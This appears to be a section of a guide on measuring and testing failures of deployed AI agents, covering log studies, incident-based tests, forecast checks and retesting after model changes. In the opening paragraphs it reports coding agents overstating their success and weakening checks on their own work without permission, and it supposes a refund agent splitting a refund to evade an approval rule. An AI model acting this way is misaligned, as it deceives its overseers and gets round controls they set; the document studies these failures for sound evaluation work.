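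In a 2026 study of coding agents, researchers examined logs from 8,600 sessions of real work, some from their own organisation and some from the public collection *SWE-chat* (2026). They found severe cases of agents claiming more success than the evidence supported in about 1.8% of sessions, and severe cases of agents weakening checks on their own work without permission in about 1.9%. A model graded the sessions using written criteria, which the researchers had revised after checking results from 100 random sessions. A second model then challenged every case that the first had rated severe. This step should remove some false alarms, but it can't recover severe cases that the first model missed.

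*SWE-chat* includes only developers who chose to publish logs of their work with coding agents, and its creators warn that these early adopters may not be typical. Nearly half of the severe cases of weakened checks came from one user, possibly because that user's instructions included rules for reviewing code. Without this user, the rate might have been closer to 1%. On the other hand, many sessions had no checks that an agent could weaken, so the rate among sessions with checks must be higher than 1.9%. The researchers also warn against using their results to rank models, because different models worked on different tasks.

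The shop's logs can mislead in the same ways. If the agent splits one refund to avoid approval, that is 0.005% of a month's 20,000 emails but 0.5% of the 200 refunds large enough to need approval. The second figure better measures the agent's tendency to avoid the rule. The shop should also check whether a few customers account for most of the failures, because the failure rate could then change sharply if those customers left or others copied them.

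### Turning incidents into tests

Anthropic recommends turning failures that users report into test cases, so that the tests reflect how people use the application. It also notes that these reports are sparse and tend to concern severe problems. In the shop, they will also include few overpayments, because customers complain when the agent refuses a refund but rarely when it pays too much.

*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service system whose logs help its developers trace a wrong answer to a particular step, such as the search for a relevant rule or the final decision. The developers also use the logs to queue cases for human review and to build sets of conversations, which they replay before adopting any update. Nothing in the logs automatically changes the live system's rules or prompts. The shop has good reason to copy this arrangement, since a customer's false claim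 about the returns policy could otherwise become part of the agent's instructions.

The shop should write several variations of each incident and hide some from whoever repairs the agent. If the repair works only on the original email, the hidden variations will probably reveal it. The shop also needs to repeat each test, since it takes about 30 clean runs to be confident that the failure rate has fallen below 10%. The results don't estimate how often the agent fails in real use, because the shop based the tests on cases that had gone wrong.

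### Comparing forecasts with results

Before release, the shop should write down the rate it expects for each event. Suppose its tests predicted that the agent would give the wrong deadline in 0.5% of the 4,000 questions about returns it gets each month, or 20 times, but staff find 48 cases. To learn why, the shop can replay that month's questions in the test environment, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4. If the agent makes about 48 mistakes in the replay, that would suggest customers are asking harder questions than those in the tests. If it makes about 20, that would suggest the test environment differs from the live system.

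Nubank's experience suggests that tests can at least help a company choose between versions. Gupta and colleagues compared 11 versions of the card-delivery agent and found that those with lower failure rates in tests tended to get higher customer satisfaction scores. This is evidence that the tests measured something customers cared about, but it doesn't show that they predicted how often rare or harmful errors would occur. Satisfaction would be a particularly poor measure of wrongful refunds, since customers who receive them will probably be pleased.

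### When to test again

A new model can make old test results obsolete. When Nubank moved its card-delivery agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the agent stopped looking up customer information before replying unless explicitly instructed to. Adding one instruction to the prompt fixed this. The bank now runs its full set of tests before changing models.

A change can also improve most results while making one much worse. Alcobaça and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-122B as a replacement for GPT-5.2 in Nubank's card-management agent. In simulation, incomplete conversations fell from 37.6% to 22.6%, but failures to retrieve a card's status rose from 2.4% to 35.2%. An average across all the tests could have hidden this problem. The team reduced these failures by improving the prompt before trying the model with real customers. In the live test, the share of customers who resolved their problem without asking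 for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction.

It is harder to decide how much to retest after a small edit. Gupta and colleagues say that changing one step in a procedure doesn't require retesting the whole prompt. This saves time, but a model reads the whole prompt at once, so an instruction to keep replies short might also make it leave out the returns deadline. The shop could run a few hundred tests covering every serious event after each edit, and the full plan after a change of model, tools or permissions. It should also ask its supplier for a fixed model version and repeat a small set of tests every week, in case something changes without notice.

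A developer also needs new tests when the agent gets a new tool. If the shop lets the agent change delivery addresses, a thief could try to redirect someone else's parcel, and none of the earlier clean conversations would show whether the agent would allow it.
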